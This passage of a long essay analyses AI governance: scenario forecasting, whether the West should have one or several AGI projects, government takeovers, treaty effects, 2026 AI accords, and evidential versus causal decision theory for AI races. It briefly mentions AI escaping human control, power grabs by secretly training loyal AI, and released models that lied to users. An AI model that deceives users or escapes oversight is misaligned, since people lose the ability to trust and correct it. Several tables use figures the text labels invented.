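Scenario scrutiny can show that a plan might succeed, but it is much weaker at showing how often, so a convincing story doesn't establish that the plan would succeed in 72% of attempts. A story follows one path, and every added detail makes that exact path less likely. Lifland describes this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he says the team wanted its earlier scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

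*AI 2040* also treats the plans unevenly. Plan A gets a year-by-year account and more than a dozen supplements, while the others get short sketches, two of which refer readers to the endings of *AI 2027* for the rest. Alexander describes the United States in the Plan A story as making only good choices. Comparing that story with Plan D's therefore means comparing a deal made by a wise government with a race run by an ordinary one. Lifland's 72% also covers worse attempts, so this problem should affect it less than it affects the story.

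Richard Ngo, who criticised the drafts and helped improve them, objected that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed another unstated assumption, that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also asked why a government that worried would not just take over the AI companies. In *AI 2040*, that happens only under Plan B, as part of a sabotage campaign against China, so none of the plans includes a government takeover without sabotage.

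Two unlikely stories would be the most informative additions for judging how much of the 47 points Plan A causes. More detail about Plan A would not settle this. In one story, a deeply worried American government proposes the deal, China refuses, and the companies race anyway. In the other, a president who cares little about AI signs the deal for an unrelated reason, such as a wider trade agreement. These correspond to the 43% and the 54% in the invented table of political concern. If Lifland and his coauthors estimated both, a reader could see how much of Plan A's advantage remains without the concern behind it.

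## Government and international projects

Anthropic's supporters want one careful company to be ahead of its rivals. Another proposal is to remove the rivalry, either by merging American AI companies into a single government project or by having several governments build advanced AI together. The leading actor here is the project that has the most capable AI when people first develop systems that could escape human control.

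### One Western project or several

The research organisation Forethought compared having one project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). "One project" means that only one organisation in the West does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the gain might be small. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

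The project's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all the West's chips would speed up the American project, and a larger lead would leave more time to pause. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own companies, stealing more, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

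Forethought's main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work closely with the president. A small group could then more easily use the AI to seize permanent control, for example by secretly training it to be loyal to them. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these policies.

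A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a bigger prize, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought expects one project would be harder to steal from but China would try harder, so China might succeed about as often. Weaker thieves cannot increase their efforts in the same way, so a merger would do more to keep dangerous models from them than from China.

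Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. That judgment depends partly on how likely a misaligned takeover is, and Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher and expects a merger to reduce it could reasonably prefer one project.

Most of these arguments are about effects, as they should be. But Forethought notes that good versions of the two options are probably correlated, because both need a competent government, either to run one project or to regulate several. Government competence is therefore a confounder. Someone who pictures a successful national project has probably pictured a government that would also have regulated separate companies well. If they compare that project with today's lightly regulated companies, they will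 attribute the benefits of better government to the merger. Forethought thinks the gap between good and bad versions of each option is larger than the gap between the options.

### Whether one failure is enough

Readers of the essay on LessWrong disagreed about what each extra project adds. One compared building a general AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are deadly, so that more projects mean more draws. A coauthor replied that a single responsible project might be enough to rescue everyone, by sharing a way to align AI or by producing strong evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power.

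Adding projects can raise the risk of catastrophe if any failure is fatal, but can lower it if one success protects everyone. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of making its AI safe. With one project, the risk is 60%. With five, it is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% under the first assumption and 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% under the second. Real projects would not be independent, since they use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If they all succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 60% however many there were.

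A critic in the discussion doubted that companies would share a solution, because it would be valuable intellectual property. The critic later pointed out that several companies had released models that lied to users, and that people, including the critic, had used them anyway because they were so capable. The coauthor agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to demand safe AI, though a typical government project might do little better. By then the coauthor was more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

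Another reader thought the essay had missed the most important effect of a merger, that it would greatly slow progress. If so, the extra time is a mediator and counts as part of the merger's effect, as does any ground China gains in the meantime.

### Takeovers in an emergency

No government has taken over a frontier AI company, so nobody knows what would lead to a takeover. In other industries, emergencies have often led to one. The United States took control of its railways in December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War. Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, five months after its customers rushed to withdraw their savings. Anyone who compared nationalised banks with private ones that year would have found the nationalised ones in worse shape, because governments take over failing banks.

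A government might take over AI companies after a serious accident, during a war scare, or when China has nearly caught up. All three are bad signs, whatever the government then does. The trigger would also affect the project's priorities, since a government reacting to an accident has a reason to put safety first, while one reacting to a narrow lead probably wants to go faster.

The numbers in this example are invented.

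| Type of future | Share of futures | How often the government takes over | Catastrophe risk without a takeover | Catastrophe risk with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| No emergency | 80% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The government takes over in 160 of 1,000 such futures, and 120 of those 160 are emergencies. Catastrophe occurs in 25% of the futures with a takeover and 12.9% of the others. In this table, a takeover never raises the risk of catastrophe, and in an emergency it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, even though the overall rates make it look as if a takeover nearly doubles the risk.

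Even read correctly, the table cannot show what an early takeover would do. A late takeover responds to an emergency, so the emergency is a confounder. An early takeover happens before anybody knows whether there will be an emergency and could change the odds of one, which would make the emergency partly a mediator. For example, closer supervision might prevent an accident, or China might see the merger as the start of a race, making a war scare more likely.

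If the government took over early in every future and emergencies still occurred in 20% of them, the risk would be 14%, slightly below the 14.8% for all the futures in the table. If the takeover raised the share of emergencies to 30%, the risk would be 16%. Acting early is safer than waiting only if that share stays below 24%. This comparison also assumes that an early project would handle an emergency as well as one created in response to it, although the early project might lack the public support and urgency.

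Some people favour an early merger because they think one is inevitable, so the government should start designing a good one now. Forethought accepts the reasoning but not the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two developers. A government can also get much of the control it wants through contracts and partnerships. If a merger were inevitable, an early takeover should be compared with an emergency one, not with futures in which companies stay private.

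### What treaties do to the states that sign them

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop general AI together. One research note tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty. Governments would choose whether to join, so if the members behaved responsibly, it would be hard to tell whether the treaty was the reason or whether only responsible governments had joined.

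Political scientists have tested this question with data on a less dramatic promise. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty agree not to restrict currency exchange for everyday foreign payments, such as bills for imports or interest on foreign loans. Acceptance is voluntary, but a country can't formally withdraw it. The IMF seldom punishes countries that break the promise.

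In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) used yearly records on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to compare countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not, adjusting for growth, currency reserves, trade shocks, IMF loans and the time since the country last had restrictions. The estimated chance of restrictions was 69% for a country that had accepted and 87% for one that had not. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last had restrictions and had almost disappeared after six years.

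Simmons's explanation was that breaking a legal promise hurts a government's reputation with investors more than merely changing policy does, so a government that has accepted Article VIII has more to lose by returning to restrictions. Simmons acknowledged in a footnote that the analysis did not model which countries chose to accept, although a reviewer had suggested that the economic variables probably accounted for this.

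Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF generally encouraged countries to lift their restrictions before signing, which helps explain the early drop.

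Von Stein also tried to adjust for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She used each country's economic circumstances to predict how likely it was to sign, then checked whether countries that signed despite a low predicted likelihood also had fewer restrictions than their circumstances would suggest. They did, with a correlation of −0.53 between the unexplained parts of the two decisions. After correcting for this, she estimated that signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter them. The governments that do sign would mostly have complied anyway.

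Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that treaties screen, but argued that a treaty can also constrain the governments that sign it. A government that means to comply when it signs may be tempted to cheat in a later crisis, and its promise then gives it a reason not to.

They also found a fault in von Stein's model. It includes a variable that marks the years after signing, which reveals who has signed, so the model can't produce reliable estimates. When they switched off its correction for unmeasured causes, the first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Selection therefore explained about 4 points, and most of the difference from the original 27 came from technical choices, especially how to adjust for the time since a country last had restrictions. This defence also weakens the original result, because Simmons's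 own model gives about 12 points when it handles time the way von Stein's does.

They instead used matching, which pairs each signer with a similar non-signer. For 66 countries, they took the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after, and searched 1,634 other six-year periods for comparisons. Each pair had the same record of restrictions in the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they also used measures such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data.

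| Method | What it adjusts for | How much less likely restrictions are among signers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Nothing | 50 points |
| Original model (2000) | Measured economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| Selection model (2005) | Measured and, in principle, unmeasured causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Matching (2005) | Measured causes, including signs of political will | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |

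The matched estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 36 points for the year of signing, and from 4 to 43 for the following year, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also cannot adjust for unmeasured factors, as Simmons and Hopkins concede. About a third of the signers had no good match, probably because many were so likely to sign that no similar country had stayed out. The result therefore applies best to countries that might well not have signed.

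Both sides found that signing had some effect soon after a country lifted its restrictions, but they disagreed about how large the effect was, how long it lasted and whether to count reforms made before signing. Simmons and Hopkins argued that a government may reform because it plans to sign, so the treaty can cause reforms before it is signed. Von Stein had answered that future signers already had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed, even long before signing, which a plan to sign can hardly explain. Both sides could be partly right. The raw 50-point gap covers all years, so it is not strictly comparable with the estimates for particular years, but the treaty's estimated effect is never much more than half of that gap.

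### Applying this to an agreement on AI

States that sign an AI treaty may be those already inclined to restraint. Von Stein cites an earlier argument that states often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. An AI agreement could achieve perfect compliance, for example, by banning a kind of system that no member was planning to build.

A country can benefit from lifting its payment restrictions alone, but a country that slows its AI development alone may fall behind. Two governments could both prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still race without an agreement. Their willingness to sign would then be a poor guide to what they would have done otherwise, and the agreement could have a large effect even if only willing states joined. Screening would also be useful in itself, because a government that learns its rival is serious has less reason to hurry.

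Verification and penalties would make an international AI agreement more likely to have an effect. The IMF publishes data on its members' restrictions, so investors can see who has broken the promise. By contrast, a secret training run might go unnoticed unless inspectors can find and monitor the chips. Penalties matter because cheating at AI could bring a decisive advantage, which might outweigh the damage to a government's reputation. Members could agree in advance that a violator loses access to foreign chips.

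Demanding entry conditions mainly improve screening. A government that must reveal where its chips are before joining will probably join only if it means to comply. Entry conditions can also constrain a government if meeting them changes what it can do later. Under *AI 2040*'s Plan A, for instance, each country would build data centres where its rival could seize them, so leaving the deal would put those data centres at risk.

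### The White House accord and the Trump–Xi talks

The agreements of late 2026 have few of these features. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four levels of checks on the companies' AI, including outside testing and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

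The companies added dates to their pledges in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

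If all six companies meet these dates, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Signing required little of them, and some had already started on similar measures. Anthropic had let METR review its risk reports, and news broke the day before the signing that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Like the countries that lifted restrictions before accepting Article VIII, the companies may have become more cautious first and then found it easy to sign. They may also have acted early because they expected the accord or feared a law.

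Comparing the signers with AI companies that stayed out would not settle whether the accord had an effect, since the non-signers may have been less careful to begin with. It would help to know what each company had planned before September, because hiring an auditor could be an effect of the accord only if the company had not already intended to do it.

The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping have produced even fewer results that anyone could check. They discussed AI safeguards earlier in 2026 without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military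 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Both armed forces may have intended to keep humans involved anyway, since generals have their own reasons not to give up command. Outsiders also have little chance of verifying the promise, because an attack that a human approved can look the same as one that a machine chose. The two governments still disagreed on questions where agreement would require them to give up more. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls also continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

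The safety channel could provide better evidence, because its use would leave a trace. If China used it to report a dangerous incident that it would otherwise have kept secret, the channel would have had an effect, whatever its founders' motives. The promises will provide the most useful evidence once the reasons for making them have gone. For example, a new American president might inherit the military pledge without sharing Trump's interest in good relations with Xi, or an auditor might object to a company's model just as a rival was about to release a better one. If the company then delayed its model, having released others despite similar objections before the accord, that would be much better evidence that the accord constrained it than the hiring of six auditors on time.

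## When the evidential figure is the right one to use

An investor deciding where to lend can rely on Article VIII even if it only screens out governments that would have broken it. Signers restrict payments less often than non-signers, and the investor doesn't need to know whether the treaty is the reason. The evidential figure is useful in the same way to people who are not choosing the leader.

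The evidential figure is the right one for a forecaster. In the invented table of close races and wide margins, 67 of the 225 futures in which China leads end in catastrophe, so the right answer to "If China leads, how likely is a catastrophe?" is the evidential 29.8%. A forecaster who gave the interventional 22% would expect only about 50 catastrophes in those 225 futures.

A country with no say in who leads AI may also need to prepare for the result. New Zealand, for example, can't choose which superpower leads, but it can stockpile food. Suppose a stockpile is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe is above 25%. New Zealand should then build one if China takes the lead, where the risk is 29.8%, but not if the United States does, where it is 17.7%. It still needs a causal estimate of how many lives the stockpile would save. If it can find out how close the race was, it should use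 that too, because the risk under a Chinese lead is 32% after a close race and 12% otherwise.

The evidential figure is also right for updating beliefs about the world when a leader emerges. An analyst who hears that China leads should raise the probability that the race was close from 50% to 89%, and expect both sides to have cut corners.

### Good news and good effects

Philosophers disagree about whether a person choosing an act should use evidential probabilities too. Kment describes the two main positions in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In evidential decision theory, an option's merit depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes, so the best act is the one whose performance would be the best news. In causal decision theory, it depends on what the person believes about the option's causal connections, so the best act is the one with the best expected effects.

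Stern's *The Chances of Choices* compares the theories using Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted the person would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted they would take both.

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box receive $900,000 on average and people who take both receive $101,000. An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box, while a causal reasoner takes both because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the prediction was.

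Kment thinks that cases like this support causal decision theory, but that examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory, so neither theory is right in every case.

### Knowing the reasons for a choice

The two theories agree more often than Newcomb's problem suggests. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) discusses a world, much like the one in the tobacco industry's theory, where smoking is harmless and a gene causes both smoking and cancer. A naive evidential reasoner there would quit smoking because smokers get cancer more often, although quitting would not change the gene.

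The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, a person who notices the urge already has evidence of having the gene. Among people with the same urge, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, so lighting a cigarette is no further evidence of having the gene.

The argument can be made general. Write X for the choice, Y for the outcome and Z for everything that directly influences the choice. Z then meets the backdoor criterion, so conditioning on it leaves only the routes by which the choice affects the outcome:

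P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | do(X), Z).

An evidential reasoner who knows Z therefore reaches the same answer as a causal one.

So evidential decision theory gives little support for citing the 12-point gap in the invented table as a reason to prevent a Chinese lead. An American official who knows how close the race is will calculate a 2-point difference, whichever decision theory they follow. An official who doesn't know how close the race is can't base a decision on that, so the decision is no evidence of how close it is. The exception is a decision influenced by something the official doesn't notice, such as a mood of alarm in Washington that happens to track how close the race is.

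People seldom know everything behind their own choices, and knowing their inclinations may not be enough. Stern describes a predictor who foresees both what a person feels inclined to do and whether they will follow through. The choice is then still evidence about the prediction, even for someone fully aware of the inclination. A technical problem also arises if Z completely determines the choice, because the other option then has a probability of zero and the ordinary formula for conditional probability gives no value for it.

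### Leaving a working system alone

Vassend argues that causal reasoning involves more than conditioning on confounders. Vassend's example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. The owner should leave it alone, because that changes nothing, while tinkering would probably make it worse.

In the formal version, a machine has a hidden state and a switch, each with two positions, and works only when the two match. Normally the switch follows the hidden state, say, 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. If someone forces the switch into either position, the machine works only 50% of the time, because the two hidden states are equally likely.

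An evidential reasoner has trouble stating the case for leaving the machine alone. The overall probability that it works must be an average of its probabilities under each possible act, weighted by how likely each act is. If the machine has a 90% chance of working when left alone and a 50% chance when tinkered with, and the owner sees a 20% chance that they will tinker, the overall probability is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Deciding to go to the cinema instead raises it to 90%, as if going to the cinema helped to keep the machine running.

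The owner cannot consistently believe both that leaving the machine alone makes no difference and that tinkering makes things worse, unless they are certain they won't tinker. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because the example has none. Causal decision theory avoids the conflict by taking the undisturbed machine, at 90%, as the baseline and asking whether each act changes it.

The owner who reasons evidentially still makes the right decision, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend accepts this but thinks that a theory of rational choice should also capture why the decision is right. Missing those reasons seems a modest failing, because deciding not to tinker is good news for someone who might have done so.

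A difference like the one between 82% and 90% also arises in practice, because forecasts about AI already allow for what governments might do. In the invented example of emergency takeovers, the risk of catastrophe was 14.8% across all futures, but it would be 16% if the government never took over a company. An official who read the overall forecast as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk.

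### When a choice counts as an intervention

Causal decision theorists who use Pearl's do-operator have to explain why a person's own act counts as an intervention. Real decisions have causes, but an intervention in a causal diagram is independent of everything that influenced the variable before.

Meek and Glymour proposed in 1994 that people should regard their options as interventions, in which case even an evidential calculation would give the causal answer. Stern objects that this is hard to believe in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has an excellent record and could not predict a choice that was an intervention. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice with causes that make it predictable is not genuine. Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that repairing the proposal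 leads back to roughly the causal decision theory of the early 1980s.

Stern proposes a stricter idea of choice, on which a choice is genuine only if no option has a higher objective chance than the others beforehand. Stern finds this idea attractive but leaves open whether it is true. Government choices would rarely meet this standard, because budgets, elections and intelligence reports make some options much more likely than others.

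Even a free choice might not have the effects a diagram suggests. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, imagine a novelist whose sales data favour romance over science fiction. The diagram treats genre as something the novelist can simply change, but a novelist who has only written science fiction may write a bad romance. There are also many ways to change a person's body mass index, including dieting and surgery, and they may affect health differently.

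Johnston and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can sometimes treat an action as an intervention. One condition is precedent, which means people have already taken every available action in all relevant circumstances, and the data include the results. The proof also requires a suitable pattern of independence in the data and an assumption about how causal mechanisms vary.

AI policy has no such precedent, because nobody has data on countries that gained a decisive lead in AI through export controls, investment or theft.

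### A rival that reasons the same way

The two theories can disagree about whether to race against a similar rival. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race, and neither will learn the other's decision in time to respond. The invented scores below rate the result for the United States from 0 to 100.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 80 | 50 |
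| US races | 83 | 53 |

Racing gains the United States 3 points whatever China does, and a Chinese decision to race costs it 30.

The American decision can be evidence about the Chinese one even though neither affects the other. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists. One puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 80%, and the other puts both at 40%. One of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, so the chance of bad air in Shanghai is 60%. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first is more likely to be right, and the chance of bad air in Shanghai rises to 67%, even though the rain has no effect on the air there.

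Two theories about superpowers can take the place of the meteorologists. According to one, each superpower has an 80% chance of racing, and according to the other, 40%. An American official who finds them equally plausible should put China's chance of racing at 60%. If the United States races, that supports the more pessimistic theory and raises the estimate for China to 67%. If the United States holds back, the estimate falls to 50%.

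An evidential reasoner scores racing at 83 − 0.67 × 30 = 63 and holding back at 80 − 0.5 × 30 = 65, and concludes that the United States should hold back. A causal reasoner uses 60% in both calculations, because the American decision doesn't change what China does. Racing then scores 65 and holding back 62, so the causal reasoner concludes that the United States should race.

The evidential case for restraint works only if the American decision shifts the estimate for China by more than 10 percentage points, since 10% of 30 is the 3 points that racing gains. The shift here is 17 points, which is enough. But if the official accepts Stern's condition for genuine choice, both theories must assign the American decision the same probability, so the decision isn't evidence for either theory over the other. The shift is then zero, and an evidential reasoner would race too.

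Knowing more about what is driving both governments' decisions would also weaken the correlation. If both are tempted to race because of the same scientific breakthrough, a president who knows about the breakthrough learns nothing more about China from deciding to race. Any remaining correlation has to come from similarities in how the two governments reason. Such similarities are more plausible between two American companies founded by former colleagues than between the American and Chinese governments.

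Both theories, however, count a rival's causal response. Suppose China can see the American decision in time, and seeing the United States race raises China's chance of racing from 50% to 70%. Racing then scores 83 − 0.7 × 30 = 62 and holding back scores 65, so a causal reasoner holds back too.

China cannot respond to an American programme that it doesn't know about, so a causal reasoner might favour pausing publicly while running a secret programme. An evidential reasoner who thinks the two governments are alike would take the decision to run a secret programme as evidence that China is running one too. Reliable inspections would let each side respond to what the other actually does, which would give both kinds of reasoner a motive for restraint. The case for a verified slowdown therefore doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct.

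### Whether people keep the two apart

Psychologists have tested whether people without special training distinguish between observing a fact and making it true. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) gave 50 students a made-up theory about substances in the blood of chimpanzees. In one version, a substance called pixin raises levels of both histamine and another substance, sonin, but histamine has no effect on sonin. The students saw a diagram of the theory and records of 20 chimpanzees. Half the animals had raised levels of every substance, and the other half had normal levels.

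The students then estimated how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have raised sonin. If a doctor finds that all 20 have raised histamine, the correct answer is 20, because they must all have raised pixin. If the doctor instead gives all 20 an injection that raises histamine, the correct answer is 10, because pixin is still raised in only half of them. The students' average answers were 17.4 and 8.5.

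Other students saw the same records with a diagram in which histamine did raise sonin. With this diagram, the correct answer was 20 in both cases, and they gave 17.4 and 17.7. Since the records were identical, the diagrams must have caused the difference between the groups. A second experiment, with 48 students, used three substances whose levels matched less closely. The table shows the average answers, with the correct ones in brackets.

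| Task | Level found to be raised | Level raised by a doctor | Level found to be normal | Level lowered by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five substances, no effect on the other substance | 17.4 (20) | 8.5 (10) | 3.0 (0) | 4.8 (10) |
| Five substances, an effect | 17.4 (20) | 17.7 (20) | 2.3 (0) | 3.6 (10) |
| Three substances, no effect | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) | 3.3 (4) | 6.3 (10) |
| Three substances, an effect | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 3.1 (4) |

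The students did worse when the doctor lowered a level. In three of the four tasks, the correct answer was that 10 animals would then have a raised level of the other substance, but the average answers ranged from 3.6 to 6.3. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that students struggled to work out what lowering a normal level would do because the records contained no such case. The students made smaller errors with three substances than with five, perhaps because the diagrams were simpler.

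The students' answers also varied widely. The answers that averaged 8.5 had a standard deviation of 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so many students were far from the correct answer of 10. As a group, the students responded to the difference between seeing and doing, but many of them may have missed it.

In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), Hagmayer and Sloman report four experiments on decision making. In two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated their own choices much as they treated interventions. On the whole, participants behaved more like causal than evidential decision theorists, which doesn't settle which theory is right. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss cases where such reasoning goes wrong, including self-deception.

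Given these results, people who confuse the two figures in arguments about AI can probably grasp the difference. But the students in the chimpanzee experiments had a diagram, and the questions stated whether a doctor had examined the animals or injected them. Someone who reads "if China leads" has to supply both the diagram and the reason for the lead. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people make deliberate decisions using simplified causal models. A simplified model of an AI race could easily leave out the factors that determine both who leads and how dangerous the race is.

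A closer test would give three groups of policy analysts the invented table of close races and wide margins. The first group would estimate the risk of catastrophe after learning that China leads, and the second would estimate the risk if someone put China in the lead. The third would be told only "if China leads", and their answers would show which of the two questions people answer when the wording doesn't specify.
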